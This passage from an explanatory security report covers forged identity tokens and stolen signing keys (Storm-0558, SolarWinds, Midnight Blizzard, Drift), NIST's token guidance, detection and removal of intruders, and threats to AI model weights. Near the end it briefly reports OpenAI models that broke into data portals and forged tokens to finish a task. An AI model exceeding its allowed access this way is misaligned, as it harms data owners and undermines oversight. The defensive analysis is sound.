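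It also affected how defenders could remove the intruders. Revoking Drift's tokens cut the thieves off from every customer's Salesforce data on the same day. Revoking tokens alone would have achieved little at Microsoft, because the intruders' applications could have requested new ones immediately, so Microsoft had to remove the applications' access. But the difference is smaller than it looks, because the Drift thieves also had refresh tokens, which they could use to get new access tokens until 20 August.

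Secrets in the stolen Salesforce records remained usable after the tokens stopped working. In IT Brew's *Forgot about Salesforce data theft* (2026), Cory Michal, security chief at the firm AppOmni, said many of them would work until each customer changed them. In January 2026 the food delivery company Grubhub confirmed a breach and extortion demands, which the news site BleepingComputer linked to data from the Drift theft. By February Salesforce had restored its connections to Salesloft's other products, but not to Drift.

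Other criminals have phoned employees, pretended to be IT support, and persuaded them to approve an application disguised as one of Salesforce's own tools, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Maps Three Salesforce Attack Paths* (2026). The application could then read whatever the employee could read. The callers got into one of Google's Salesforce accounts this way in June 2025 and took business contact details that were mostly public.

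Thefts from suppliers have also continued. On 12 June 2026 Klue, a Canadian market research company, detected an intruder in the systems that connect its product to customers' sales data. *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026) names the security firms Huntress and Tanium among the affected customers. Ten months earlier, Google had also listed Tanium among the organisations potentially exposed through Drift.

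## Storing, rotating and isolating signing keys

Storm-0558 and the SolarWinds intruders held signing keys, unlike Midnight Blizzard and the Drift thieves. Someone who holds a key can forge tokens for as long as services accept that key. An identity provider can store the key where nobody can copy it, control who can get something signed with it, and replace it often. Each measure protects against a different risk, so a provider that has only one is still exposed in other ways.

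### Copying a key and borrowing it

If Larkfield, the fictional cloud company, kept its signing key in a file on the server that handles sign-ins, an intruder who took over the server could copy the file, leave, and forge tokens from anywhere. A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that prevents this by holding the key and not giving it out. The server sends the module the text of a token, and the module returns a signature.

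The module cannot check whether a real sign-in lies behind the request. An intruder who controls the server can write a token in the name of the Alder Institute's finance director, send it to the module and get a correct signature back. He can do this without a copy of the key for as long as he can reach the module. Galluzzo and Regenscheid therefore treat the theft of keys and the exposure of signing functions as separate threats.

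The hardware still helps, because the intruder has to stay in Larkfield's network to forge more tokens, and somebody may notice him there. Once Larkfield removes him, he has only the tokens that were already signed. But he chose their expiry times himself, so some may last a long time. Larkfield should therefore replace the key after such an intrusion, even if it is certain that nobody copied the key.

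To protect the signing process itself, Larkfield has to limit who can request a signature. It could run the signing program on separate machines that do nothing else. The program could also write each token itself, after confirming that a sign-in took place, instead of signing whatever text it receives. To forge a token, an intruder on the sign-in server would then have to break into the signing machines too, or fake the evidence of a sign-in.

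Microsoft and the NSA both recommend hardware security modules for AD FS keys, but the NSA's advice came in December 2020, days after the SolarWinds campaign became public. A module would have prevented the intruders from copying a victim's key, though anyone who controlled the account that runs AD FS could still have used the key from inside the network. This would still have helped the victims, because an intruder with a copied key can read cloud mail for months without returning to the network he stole it from.

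Hardware also protects only the copies of a key that are inside it. Providers often need the same key on several machines so that sign-in continues if one fails, and they need a backup in case all of them do. The December 2025 draft by Galluzzo and Regenscheid advises against ever sending a private key between systems in readable form. It recommends encrypting backups with another key held in tamper-evident hardware and having at least two people carry out any manual step. A forgotten copy can easily defeat these protections, as with the imported keys behind Silver SAML, which can turn up on an administrator's laptop.

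The draft compares four ways to isolate a key.

| Method | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware security module | Strongest set of security features | Can be slower or more expensive |
| Security chip or secure area inside a server | Resists tampering | Fewer features, and often less separate from the rest of the server |
| Confidential computing, which uses hardware to close off part of a server from its own operating system | Can be faster or cheaper than dedicated hardware | Gives attackers more to attack |
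| Software isolation | Handles large volumes quickly | More exposed to copying and accidental leaks |

### What a 90-day limit would have changed

Microsoft created the consumer signing key in 2016 and revoked it on 24 June 2023, so services accepted it for between six and a half and seven and a half years. If Microsoft had replaced the key every 90 days, it would have made 26 to 30 replacements in that period.

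An attacker who copies a signing key once can use it only until the key is replaced. If keys are replaced every 90 days, that is at most 90 days, and 45 on average if the theft happens on a random day. Microsoft's leading but unproven hypothesis is that Storm-0558 accessed the key during its break-in of April to August 2021. With 90-day replacement, even a copy made on the last day of August would have stopped working by the end of November 2021, more than 17 months before the first known forgery.

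A thief who keeps his access can copy each new key. The table shows how many keys he would have had to copy to forge tokens throughout the 662 days from the end of August 2021 to the revocation in June 2023. The last column is based on a purely illustrative one-in-ten risk of discovery for each copy.

| Longest life of a key | Keys to copy in 662 days | Chance that the provider discovers him |
|---|---|---|
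| No limit | 1 | 10% |
| One year | 2 | 19% |
| 90 days | 8 | 57% |
| 30 days | 23 | 91% |

Rotation therefore forces an intruder to steal each new key, and each theft may fail. The real benefit could be much smaller than the figures in the last column, because the risks of successive thefts are unlikely to be independent. An intruder who has hidden a program that copies every new key may face little extra risk, and shorter key lives achieve little until the provider finds the program. Rotation works best alongside isolated storage, which makes each new theft difficult.

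These figures also assume that services stop accepting a key when it expires. Microsoft no longer meant to sign with the 2016 key, so it could have obeyed a limit on signing while its services still accepted tokens forged with that key. The draft therefore recommends removing retired keys from the lists that providers publish, and requires the provider to destroy every copy of the private key, including backups.

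Frequent rotation can cause outages, because people cannot sign in if a provider starts signing with a new key before every service has the matching public key. Microsoft stopped rotating its consumer keys in 2021 after an outage that it linked to the manual rotation process. To avoid such outages, the draft recommends that software replace each key before it expires and that services accept both the old and new keys for a period. It also recommends keeping an inventory of every key, with its purpose, its location and the date by which it should be retired.

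### From the draft to the final NIST guidance

The US government's advice on this is in NIST IR 8587, drafted by Galluzzo and Regenscheid. An executive order of June 2025 directed NIST to write guidelines on how cloud providers manage access tokens and keys (Wiley Connect, *Updates to NIST Cybersecurity Guidance Show Continued Focus on Cloud Services*). The report also builds on recent changes to NIST's general catalogue of security controls (gHale, 2026, *Protecting Online Identity, Access Tokens*). Those changes include a control for identity providers that NIST added in November 2023 in response to attacks on tokens.

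NIST and CISA published the final version on 15 September 2026. US agencies rate each of their systems as low, moderate or high impact, depending on how much harm a failure would do, and much of the advice depends on the rating. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens* reports these main points:

- Providers should replace signing keys for high-impact systems at least every 90 days, and all others within a year.
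- At moderate impact and above, keys must be in hardware-backed or otherwise isolated storage, and never kept persistently on the servers that use them.
- High-impact systems must also do their signing in an isolated environment.
- Access and identity tokens should last no more than an hour, and services must reject expired ones.
- Every token must name its audience, and a service must reject a token that does not.
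- Nobody should write tokens, or personal data from them, to logs.

The word "must" has limited force here because following the guidance is voluntary unless a government policy or an agreement, such as a contract, requires it. A federal agency could demand 90-day keys when it buys a cloud service, and a university could ask for the same, but a provider that declined would not be breaking any rule.

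The main changes since December 2025 concern signing keys. Biometric Update compares the two versions.

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Life of a provider's key shared by several tenants | 30 days | Up to 90 days at high impact, under a year otherwise |
| Life of a provider's key for one tenant | 3 months | The same limits |
| Life of a key on an organisation's own servers | 1 year | The same limits |
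| Signing for high-impact systems | Hardware security module required | Isolation required, which may be a protected execution environment or a remote signing service |
| Key storage at moderate impact and above | Hardware-based | Hardware-based, hardware-backed or otherwise isolated |

The draft based key lifetimes on where the system ran and how many tenants a key covered, while the final version bases them on potential harm. The final version is stricter for an agency that runs a high-impact AD FS server, whose key may now sign for 90 days instead of a year. It is looser for a provider's shared key, the kind that made Storm-0558 so damaging, which may now last at least three times as long. NIST still wants providers to document key lifetimes based on risk, and a careful provider would give a key that covers many customers a shorter one. The draft was better on this point because it explicitly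 recommended doing so.

NIST attributed the changes to the nearly 250 comments on the draft. MeriTalk's *CISA, NIST Finalize Cloud Identity Token Security Guidelines* reports that NIST described the advice on protecting keys as less prescriptive and more focused on security outcomes. Providers may have disliked the hardware rule because of speed or cost, since the draft acknowledges that confidential computing can be faster or cheaper than dedicated devices.

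Relaxing the rule was defensible. A hardware module stops keys from being copied, but a provider could have satisfied the draft by connecting one to a poorly protected server that any intruder could use to request signatures. The final version calls for isolated signing, which addresses that problem more directly. But customers will find it harder to tell whether a provider complies. An agency can expect a yes or no when it asks whether a provider has a certified module, whereas "isolated" covers designs of very different strength, some of which the draft described as easier to attack.

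According to Infosecurity Magazine's paraphrase, the final report also describes the Storm-0558 key as "exposed by mistake". If the paraphrase is accurate, the report presents Microsoft's unproven hypothesis as settled. The storage advice is sensible either way, but nobody can say whether following it would have prevented the theft.

### Shorter and bound tokens

The one-hour limit mostly helps against theft, because a forger with the signing key can write another token when the first expires. The limit is also less strict than it sounds, since Galluzzo and Regenscheid allow refresh tokens to last longer. The identity provider can refuse each time Mara's software exchanges a refresh token for a new access token, so if an administrator cancels Mara's session, her access should end within about an hour. The draft suggests adjusting the limit where a provider can cancel tokens or detect their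 misuse, and considering single-use tokens for the riskiest applications.

The audience rule in the final guidance requires a service to reject a token with no audience field. Without the rule, a service that compares the field with its own name might accept such a token because it finds no mismatch. The draft guidance also recommended that the service raise an alert immediately.

A bound token gives more protection, since a copy is useless without a second secret. The main OAuth standard for this is DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession). Mara's mail app creates a key pair and sends the public key to the identity provider, which puts a fingerprint of that key in her token. With each request, the app sends a short message signed with its private key, and the mail service checks that the key that signed it matches the fingerprint. A thief who has copied only the token cannot sign these messages.

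DPoP would have made the Drift theft harder if the private keys had been stored out of the thieves' reach. It does not help against an intruder who controls Mara's phone and uses the key there, just as a hardware module does not help against an intruder who can send it requests. DPoP also does nothing against Golden SAML or the theft of a provider's key, because a forger can write the fingerprint of his own key into the token.

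### What Microsoft says it has changed

Microsoft has reported progress on all three protections under its Secure Future Initiative. In September 2024 it said that its consumer and enterprise sign-in systems, in both the public and US government clouds, now created, stored and automatically rotated their signing keys in a hardware security module service. In April 2025 it announced, according to The Hacker News, that it had moved consumer token signing to virtual machines protected by confidential computing and was moving Entra ID signing as well.

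These changes address what went wrong in 2023. With automatic rotation, replacing keys no longer depends on staff, who had stopped doing it by hand. Hardware storage makes it much harder for a key to end up in a file or a crash dump, and isolated signing protects against an intruder in the company's network, such as Storm-0558 in 2021. But nobody knows whether these changes block the method used to steal the key.

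Two other changes address mistakes that better key storage would not have prevented. Microsoft said that by April 2025 one standard library validated 90% of the Entra ID tokens for its own applications. This is close to the Board's recommendation of a common library, although the remaining 10% could include old services that few people maintain. Microsoft also said in September 2024 that it had removed 730,000 unused applications and 5.75 million inactive tenants. In 2023, Midnight Blizzard needed only one leftover of this kind, an old test application with powerful permissions. The removal figures do not show how many powerful applications remain.

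All these figures come from Microsoft, and no outside body appears to have published an audit of them. The best independent evidence is less favourable. In July 2025, three months after the April report, Dirk-jan Mollema found that an old Microsoft interface accepted a token from one tenant for use in another. He was testing validation rather than key storage, so his discovery is not evidence against the hardware modules or the new rotation system. But a serious validation error had survived well over a year of the programme, and an outsider found it before Microsoft did.

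### Who checks the providers

The Board wanted regular outside checks of this kind, so it recommended that CISA ask the major cloud providers every year which security practices they had adopted and publish the answers. CISA does not appear to have published any such review.

In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees CISA, ended the memberships of all its advisory committees, including the Board. The Board's members were investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese espionage campaign against American telephone companies, and never completed the review. Their dismissal did not cancel the Board's recommendation to CISA, but it removed the people most likely to follow up on it.

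NIST IR 8587 covers many of the same practices, without the yearly check. According to Help Net Security, cloud providers are responsible for protecting their keys and offering customers security features and logs, and customers are responsible for configuring and monitoring what they use. Under the draft, customers were expected to evaluate a provider's sign-in systems themselves, although it acknowledged that agencies "do not always have the visibility they need" into the services they buy.

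A large government department may be able to get detailed answers from Microsoft or Google about where a key is stored and who can request a signature, but the Alder Institute probably cannot, and it has no published comparison to consult. Several of the companies that the Board wanted CISA to examine, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, contributed to the guidance through a CISA programme for working with industry. Their knowledge probably made the guidance more practical, but none of them has to report publicly on whether it follows the advice.

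## Detecting false access and removing the intruder

A customer that cannot inspect its provider's signing keys can still look for signs of their misuse. Examining the tokens does not help, because a forger with the right key can make them pass every validation check, so the evidence has to come from records the forger does not write.

### Matching sign-ins with issued tokens

An identity provider can record every token it issues, and a relying service can record every token it accepts. The matching test compares these two logs. Suppose the Alder Institute's storage service logs that user 48213 signed in with token number 7731-0052. If the identity provider issued that token, its log should have an entry with the same number, user and service. If it has no such entry, either somebody else made the token or the identity provider failed to record it.

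Google's services check a record of issued tokens before they open a file. The matching test works on the same principle but usually compares logs afterwards, when the forger may already have copied the file.

Like Google's record, the test detects only forged tokens. It would have found a match for every token that Midnight Blizzard's applications used to read Microsoft's mail, so it would have flagged none of them.

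Investigators used the same reasoning at a US think tank in 2020, when the security firm Volexity (2020) was removing a group it called Dark Halo. The group later got into the same think tank through SolarWinds' Orion software. According to an extract in Vumetric's *Group Behind SolarWinds Hack Bypassed MFA to Access Emails* (2020), the mail server's log showed that the intruder had given a correct username and password without facing a second-factor prompt. The separate server that handled second factors had no record of any sign-in attempt for that account. Volexity found that the intruder had presented a cookie linked to a second-factor session, and ruled out the hijacking of a real session. The mail server had accepted the cookie even though no second-factor check had taken place.

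### Who holds each record

An organisation that runs its own identity provider can do the matching test itself. The Alder Institute's AD FS server records the assertions it issues, and the cloud provider gives the institute a log of sign-ins to its tenant. An intruder who controls the AD FS server might tamper with its log, so the institute should immediately copy each entry to a separate system.

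When an intruder has stolen the cloud provider's key, both records are in the provider's systems, and customers see only what the provider shows them. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the logs Microsoft gave customers in 2023 did not show how the tokens in the Storm-0558 intrusion were related. The board recommended that providers link all tokens from one sign-in and show the links in customers' logs.

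Microsoft could compare its mail and sign-in records, and its analysis of 14 July 2023 describes how it did so. Investigators first assumed that malware on customers' devices was stealing genuine tokens (Microsoft, 2023). Microsoft's mail service exchanges a sign-in token for a credential of its own, and after several days the investigators found that the intruders' mail credentials did not match any sign-in tokens in the company's logs. They then suspected a stolen enterprise key, and later discovered that the signatures came from the consumer key. The investigation took ten days from the State Department's report, although Microsoft had held both sets of records throughout.

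Only Microsoft could identify most of the victims, and they had to accept much of what it told them. It informed the Commerce Department on 23 June and at first dated the theft of the department's data to 21 June. Logs that Microsoft supplied later showed that the first access was on 6 June. The department asked for the internal logs behind Microsoft's findings but received only part of them. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre could not verify what Microsoft said about earlier activity because the victims lacked the necessary logs. In its first public notice, on 11 July, Microsoft said its investigations indicated that customers it had not contacted were unaffected (Microsoft, 2023), which most of them had no way to check.

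The FBI learned that some victims had dismissed Microsoft's warnings as spam, and decided to contact every account owner it had identified. The Board recommended a distinctive alert on people's phones, modelled on the "amber alert" for abducted children.

Customers can now do part of the matching test for Microsoft's cloud. *Full Disclosure* (nyxgeek, 2026), a post for the security firm TrustedSec, describes comparing the sign-in log with a log of requests to Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs read mail, files and directories. Each request carries an identifier for the sign-in behind it, and a request without a matching sign-in needs an explanation. But both logs still come from Microsoft, and the comparison covers only requests through Graph, so it would have missed Storm-0558, which read mail through Outlook on the web.

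### How each intrusion came to light

The victims first detected all three espionage campaigns without the matching test. FireEye noticed an unfamiliar phone, and the State Department and Microsoft noticed unusual access to mail.

| Intrusion | Earliest known activity against the victims | Discovery | Finder | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds campaign | March 2020, first tainted updates | Late November 2020 | FireEye | About 8 months |
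| Storm-0558 | 15 May 2023 | 15 and 16 June 2023 | US State Department | About 1 month |
| Midnight Blizzard at Microsoft | Late November 2023 | 12 January 2024 | Microsoft | About 7 weeks |

The first figure would be more than a year if counted from the break-in at SolarWinds in autumn 2019. FireEye's chief executive did not tell Congress when the intruders had entered FireEye's own network, so its staff may have found them less than eight months after they arrived. The second figure relies on Microsoft's 30-day logs, but Microsoft's tracking of the group's servers gives some independent support for 15 May, when the first server dedicated to replaying tokens appeared.

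In 2020, FireEye's security staff received an alert that a second phone had been registered to receive sign-in codes for an employee's account. Such alerts are common when popular new phones come out, but the staff asked the employee, who had not registered the phone (Mandia, 2021, *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*). According to Dark Reading's *FireEye's Mandia*, the alert had at first been rated "severity-zero".

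FireEye announced on 8 December that a state-sponsored attacker had got in, but did not yet know how. More than 100 employees investigated, and after exhausting nearly every other lead, they took apart the software on a SolarWinds server. Charles Carmakal, an executive at FireEye's Mandiant division, said the team looked through 50,000 lines of code, according to Bloomberg Law's *FireEye Discovered SolarWinds Breach While Probing Own Hack* (2020). FireEye told SolarWinds on 12 December and made the campaign public the next day in *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020).

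An intruder who got in only with forged assertions would not have needed to register a phone, so this alarm would not have gone off. Mandia said the other victims did not know about the intrusion until the police or a company such as FireEye or Microsoft told them.

By 2023, the State Department had written its own rules for detecting unusual access to mailboxes, based on three years of experience. The rules, one of which staff called "Big Yellow Taxi", used MailItemsAccessed, a log of access to mail in Exchange Online. They listed every application that opened the department's mailboxes and compared its behaviour with what was normal for it.

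The State Department's security team noticed anomalies on 15 June, and the next day its detection rule, Big Yellow Taxi, produced several alerts. The activity could have been innocent, and the rule had given false alarms before. The team rated the event as moderate but investigated it and contacted Microsoft that day.

CISA later tested how much of their activity the intruders could have hidden. It could not forge a token without the stolen key, so it used its own tokens to copy mail in the same way. The intruders controlled the contents of their tokens, but Microsoft's mail service still created MailItemsAccessed entries recording which messages they opened. CISA concluded that Storm-0558 could not have avoided leaving these entries.

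**Microsoft, 2024.** Microsoft's investigators found Midnight Blizzard by reviewing activity in Exchange Web Services, an interface that programs use to read mail, and combining it with audit logs and their knowledge of the group. Searching for known hostile network addresses would not have worked because the group constantly changed the home internet connections it used.

Microsoft advised customers to monitor what their applications do. One of its alerts fires when an application starts reading far more mail within a few days of receiving a new secret or certificate. Another fires when someone gives an application the role that opens every mailbox, as Midnight Blizzard did. An administrator then has to decide whether the change was legitimate, because the identity system treats legitimate and malicious changes alike.

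### A thousand false alarms or one

The matching test can flag genuine sign-ins as forgeries, because records also go missing when an entry arrives late, a server drops it or a system writes it to a different log. If 0.1% of genuine sign-ins had no matching record, the test would wrongly flag one in every 1,000.

A service with a million sign-ins a day then gets 1,000 false alerts a day. If an analyst needs ten minutes for each, checking them all takes about 167 hours, which would occupy 21 people working eight-hour shifts. A forger who signs in five times would add five alerts, so only about one alert in 200 would be real.

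A store of model weights might receive only 200 reads a day from authorised staff and programs. A detector that wrongly flags one read in 1,000 would then raise one false alert every five days, which one person could investigate thoroughly. If a forger read the store five times in a day, nearly all of that day's alerts would be real.

A large service can get closer to the second situation by applying the test only to administrators or to its most sensitive data. It can also reduce the number of missing records. When nyxgeek first tried the comparison at a larger organisation, it produced many false alarms because it left out sign-ins by programs and sign-ins that happen without a user typing anything, which Microsoft keeps in separate logs. Most of the false alarms disappeared once the comparison included them, using a method that another researcher, Fabian Bader, had already published. But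 even at a tenth of the invented error rate, the large service would have 100 false alerts a day.

### Paying for logs, and keeping them

The State Department could use MailItemsAccessed only because it had bought Microsoft's G5 licence for government customers, which included extra logging. Few if any other victims had the licence. In June 2023 Microsoft could switch on the fuller logging for victims without it, but had not collected their earlier records. Without the State Department's purchase, the intruders might have gone on reading mail for much longer.

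The Board said that providers should stop charging extra for security logs. It accepted that logs alone would not be enough, because the MailItemsAccessed log is so large that few organisations studied it in detail, and smaller ones would struggle to. A free log still helps a small organisation after someone else alerts it to an intrusion, because its investigators can see which messages the intruder opened.

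Lawmakers also criticised Microsoft for the charge, and in July 2023 it agreed to offer enhanced logging free, according to CIO Dive. Microsoft said in January 2024 that it had extended the audit logging it used to find Midnight Blizzard to more customers in 2023. But in March 2026 customers still needed Microsoft's E5 licence to collect the log of Graph requests, nyxgeek reported, so those without the licence could not do even the partial matching test.

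The Board proposed that every access to customers' data be logged, including access by the provider's own staff, and that customers be able to see these logs free of charge for at least six months. Six months of logs would have covered the Storm-0558 and Midnight Blizzard intrusions from their first known days, but would have been too short for the SolarWinds campaign, which FireEye discovered about eight months after the first tainted updates.

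The Board wanted providers to keep logs for the identity system itself much longer. It said providers should log every access to their private keys, examine the logs continuously, and keep them for as long as a key is in use and at least two years after it expires. They should keep some especially valuable logs for ten years or more. Under this rule, Microsoft would have had records of access to the 2016 key from its creation, and in 2023 could have searched them for the theft.

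### Gaps in the sign-in log

Customers who compare logs have to assume that the sign-in log is complete. In July 2026 the security firm Proofpoint reported in *OAuth Client ID Spoofing* that attackers had been testing passwords by making sign-in requests in the name of applications that did not exist. Entra ID refused the requests, but its replies differed depending on whether the password was right. The log showed only failed attempts, so an administrator might not have realised that an attacker knew a working password.

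Proofpoint described two campaigns that used this method. One targeted more than a million accounts in nearly 4,000 tenants between January and March 2026, and its many failed logins locked out about 28% of the targeted users. The other began in December 2025 and targeted more than two million users. Proofpoint did not say how many correct passwords the attackers found. Yaniv Miron, Proofpoint's director of threat research, told The Hacker News that other companies' identity systems might have similar weaknesses.

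The matching test cannot detect these attempts, because the identity provider issues no token and no service grants access. Proofpoint advised defenders to look for sign-in records without an application name and to treat the error for an unrecognised application as a possible sign that somebody has the user's password.

The gaps nyxgeek found were more serious in one respect. Since 2023 the researcher has found four ways to check a password without the success appearing in the sign-in log. The two most recent also produced working tokens, and Microsoft fixed them in October and November 2025. Microsoft rated the one that nyxgeek reported only moderate in severity, which the researcher disputed because so many administrators rely on the log. The matching test does help here, because a token that Microsoft issued without recording it looks like a forged one, and the Graph log showed requests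 with no matching sign-in.

### Removing the intruder

An organisation that finds forged tokens has to close every route the intruder may have prepared for getting back in. In December 2020 the US National Security Agency warned that intruders who got in through SolarWinds might forge credentials to keep their access, according to Krebs on Security (2020). FireEye, Microsoft and GoDaddy had activated a "kill switch" that disabled the back door in Orion, but, as Mandia told Congress, this did not remove intruders already inside a victim's network.

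Suppose the Alder Institute finds assertions forged with its own AD FS key. It should work in this order:

1. It removes the intruder from its own network, and above all from the AD FS server. If he is still there, he can copy the next key too.
2. It replaces the signing certificate, the file that contains the public key, together with its private key. Then it does this a second time.
3. It ends all open sessions and clears the credentials that its services have stored.
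4. It looks for identity providers, applications and application credentials that the intruder added to its tenant, and deletes them.
5. It resets the passwords and second factors that he may have stolen or replaced.

The second replacement in step 2 is necessary because AD FS and the cloud can both keep trusting the old certificate alongside the new one. After one replacement, the stolen key belongs to the old certificate and may still work. After the second, the first replacement becomes the old certificate, and the stolen key is no longer trusted. Administrators should confirm that the cloud has the new certificate each time, to avoid an outage.

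Step 3 is necessary because a service may stop relying on a token soon after accepting it. The storage service can open a session for Mara at 14:20 and keep it open after the institute replaces the key. In the Storm-0558 intrusion, a design flaw also let the group use a mail token it already had to get a new one. Microsoft therefore had to invalidate the key, stop these renewals, and clear stored credentials in several systems.

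Resetting passwords comes last because it closes none of the routes in steps 2 to 4, and doing it first could warn the intruder while those routes are still open. The institute should still reset them, because the SolarWinds intruders also collected ordinary passwords.

Removal can also fail because the intruder finds a new way in. At the think tank that Volexity helped, Dark Halo had several back doors and went undetected for several years. After the first removal, it returned through a flaw in the mail server software, and it got in a third time through Orion.

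Investigators sometimes have reasons to delay removing an intruder. In 2023, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had to decide whether to shut down the affected systems or leave them running so that it could study the intrusion and make sure its countermeasures worked. Microsoft had better evidence that it had shut out Storm-0558. The Board reported that the group tried and failed to make new tokens with the invalidated key, and almost immediately began sending phishing emails to get back into the same mailboxes.

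### When did Microsoft revoke the stolen key?

According to the Board's dates, Microsoft revoked the consumer key on 24 June 2023, two days before the discovery that the intruders were using it. The analysis Microsoft published on 14 July gives a different sequence.

| Date in 2023 | Microsoft's action |
|---|---|
| 26 June | Outlook on the web stops renewing the tokens that the intruders already have |
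| 27 June | Outlook on the web stops accepting tokens signed with the stolen key |
| 29 June | Microsoft finishes replacing the key and revokes all the consumer signing keys valid at the time |
| 3 July | Microsoft blocks tokens already signed with the key for the affected personal accounts |

Microsoft's dates are more likely to be right. On those dates, the discovery comes before the response. They also agree with Wiz's finding that Microsoft removed the key from its public list between 27 June and 5 July, and with the Board's figure of at least six weeks' access to some mailboxes, since 15 May to 27 June is 43 days.

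The Board cites Microsoft's analysis and an unnamed source for the 24 June date, but the analysis lists no action on that day. Microsoft may have taken an earlier step that it described to the Board in private, since the Board's own list of repairs also starts on 24 June. If so, that step did not stop the group's work. Microsoft saw one of the group's token-replay servers still running on 25 June and new ones appearing on 28 and 29 June. The last of them shut down on 4 July.

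The group therefore probably lost access to government mail on 27 June, when Microsoft stopped accepting the key in Outlook on the web. Personal accounts may have remained exposed for up to six more days, until Microsoft blocked the tokens the group had already made.

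## What the three incidents show about access to model weights

None of the three campaigns is known to have reached an AI model's weights. They matter to AI developers because of how the intruders got in, and the argument for that relevance has three premises.

1. People and programs read model weights through cloud accounts, and the rights of those accounts rest on an identity provider's tokens.
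2. Anyone who can make tokens that the relying service accepts, or who controls a privileged application, gets those rights without passing a second factor.
3. State intelligence services have done this to government agencies and to Microsoft, itself a leading identity provider.

So where no independent check exists, a developer that loses control of its identity provider also loses the weights.

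The conclusion applies only to developers without an independent check, so the argument could be sound and still not describe a particular company.

Model weights would be worth a state's effort to steal. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, a rival country that stole the weights of a leading model could erase years of technological advantage. A thief could also remove the model's safeguards. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US research organisation RAND compared the reported cost of training Google's Gemini Ultra, nearly $200 million, with the cost of running a stolen model, which would be less than half a cent for roughly 750 words.

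### How people and programs reach the weights

Harrow Labs, a fictional AI developer, keeps its best model's weights in cloud storage. Priya, a researcher, signs in through the company's identity provider and loads the weights to study them. A serving program, which answers customers' questions, also reads the weights. Each time it starts on a new machine, it presents its own credential and receives a token that lets it do so. Like the Alder Institute's backup program, it has an application permission because nobody is there to type a password.

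RAND based its report partly on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies. Under its most basic security benchmark, weights are kept mainly in the data centres of ordinary cloud providers, and staff use single sign-on. The report also notes that many ways of working, including popular software for debugging models, give full access to the weights. The report is good evidence of common practice, although its benchmark is not a survey of what companies do.

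The developers themselves have said less about sign-in. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards that it calls ASL-3. *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights and a list of the programs allowed to run on company devices. Anthropic also placed "preliminary" limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. In a longer report on the same safeguards, it admitted that its first implementation would almost certainly not be perfect.

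OpenAI made a shorter statement when RAND's work on weights was new, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. The company named Microsoft as its technology partner and said it gave outsiders access to its most capable models only through an API, which returns a model's answers, so that the weights "remain controlled".

These statements do not specify which identity provider issues the tokens for the weight store, who can use that provider's signing keys, or whether the system that records approvals trusts the same provider. Anthropic has not published its speed limit either. Developers have reason to keep such details private, and RAND recommends that the most secure developers treat them as sensitive. The first premise is probably true of most large developers, because cloud services ordinarily work this way, but outsiders cannot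 confirm it for any one company.

A developer that runs its own identity provider is still exposed to identity attacks. Microsoft ran its own when Midnight Blizzard read its leaders' email.

### Two approvals from one identity provider

The earlier campaigns show that the second premise holds for mail. At Harrow Labs, one attacker could forge a token in Priya's name, and another could take over the serving program and receive genuine tokens in the program's name. Neither would have to pass a phone prompt.

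Suppose Harrow Labs has a two-person rule like Anthropic's, so Priya's token alone would not open the weights. If the approval system recognises Priya and her manager by tokens from one identity provider, a forger with that provider's key can impersonate both of them. RAND worried about a similar attack, in which someone controls several employees' devices and uses them to propose and approve a malicious change overnight. For its more demanding benchmarks, it recommended a delay of at least 24 hours so that other staff could see the change and block it.

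Harrow Labs can encrypt the stored weights and keep the decryption key in a separate key service. But if that service releases the key to any account with a valid token, an attacker who can forge tokens can get the key the same way he gets the encrypted weights.

RAND defines an independent security layer as one that should stay secure even if every other layer has completely failed. A second approval or an encryption key meets this definition only if the identity provider cannot supply that approval or key. The public statements do not show whether the approval rules at Anthropic or any other developer meet it.

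US agencies have linked all three campaigns to states, so the third premise needs little more support. States may no longer be the only threat. *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that OpenAI's models had been asked to look up public data and instead broke into live data portals, forged tokens and copied records that were not public. A data portal's tokens may be far easier to forge than a large cloud provider's, so the incident does not show that an AI model could repeat what Storm-0558 did.

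### Where RAND placed identity attacks in 2024

RAND listed 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine categories, and put the SolarWinds forgeries in the category of attacks that undermine the access control system itself. RAND explained that attackers rarely break the encryption behind such a system and more often take over an authority that issues credentials, which can give them much more access than they had before.

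RAND classed Storm-0558 as a supply chain attack because the victims' email was stolen through a service they had bought. Its next example is the 2022 breach of Okta, an identity provider, which let the hacking group Lapsus$ reach 366 companies. Okta was itself breached through a supplier. RAND's two categories separate organisations whose own key is stolen from those whose provider's key is stolen, and an AI developer that uses a cloud provider has to consider both.

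The report also defines five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable attacker and each including all the measures below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Independent security layers | Limit on data leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Not specified | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Not specified | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | 2 | For researchers who run their own code on the weights, about 1% of the weights' size a year |
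| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | 4 | About 5% a year over all connections, enforced by hardware |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 | Isolated storage, with at most 50 gigabytes a month leaving it |

The SL3 limit is one of three options RAND offered for staff access, and RAND wanted more research before anyone settled the SL4 figure.

RAND recommends single sign-on from SL1 because it gives attackers fewer sign-in methods to attack. A second factor also appears at SL1, but independent layers first appear at SL3. A developer that has reached only SL2 can therefore follow all of RAND's advice for that level and still depend on one identity provider. This is a reasonable order of work, since most attackers cannot forge a provider's tokens, but the developer should not expect to stop the groups in this history.

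The SVR fits RAND's description of the attackers that SL4 is meant to stop, but stopping one of the SVR's highest-priority operations would require SL5. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

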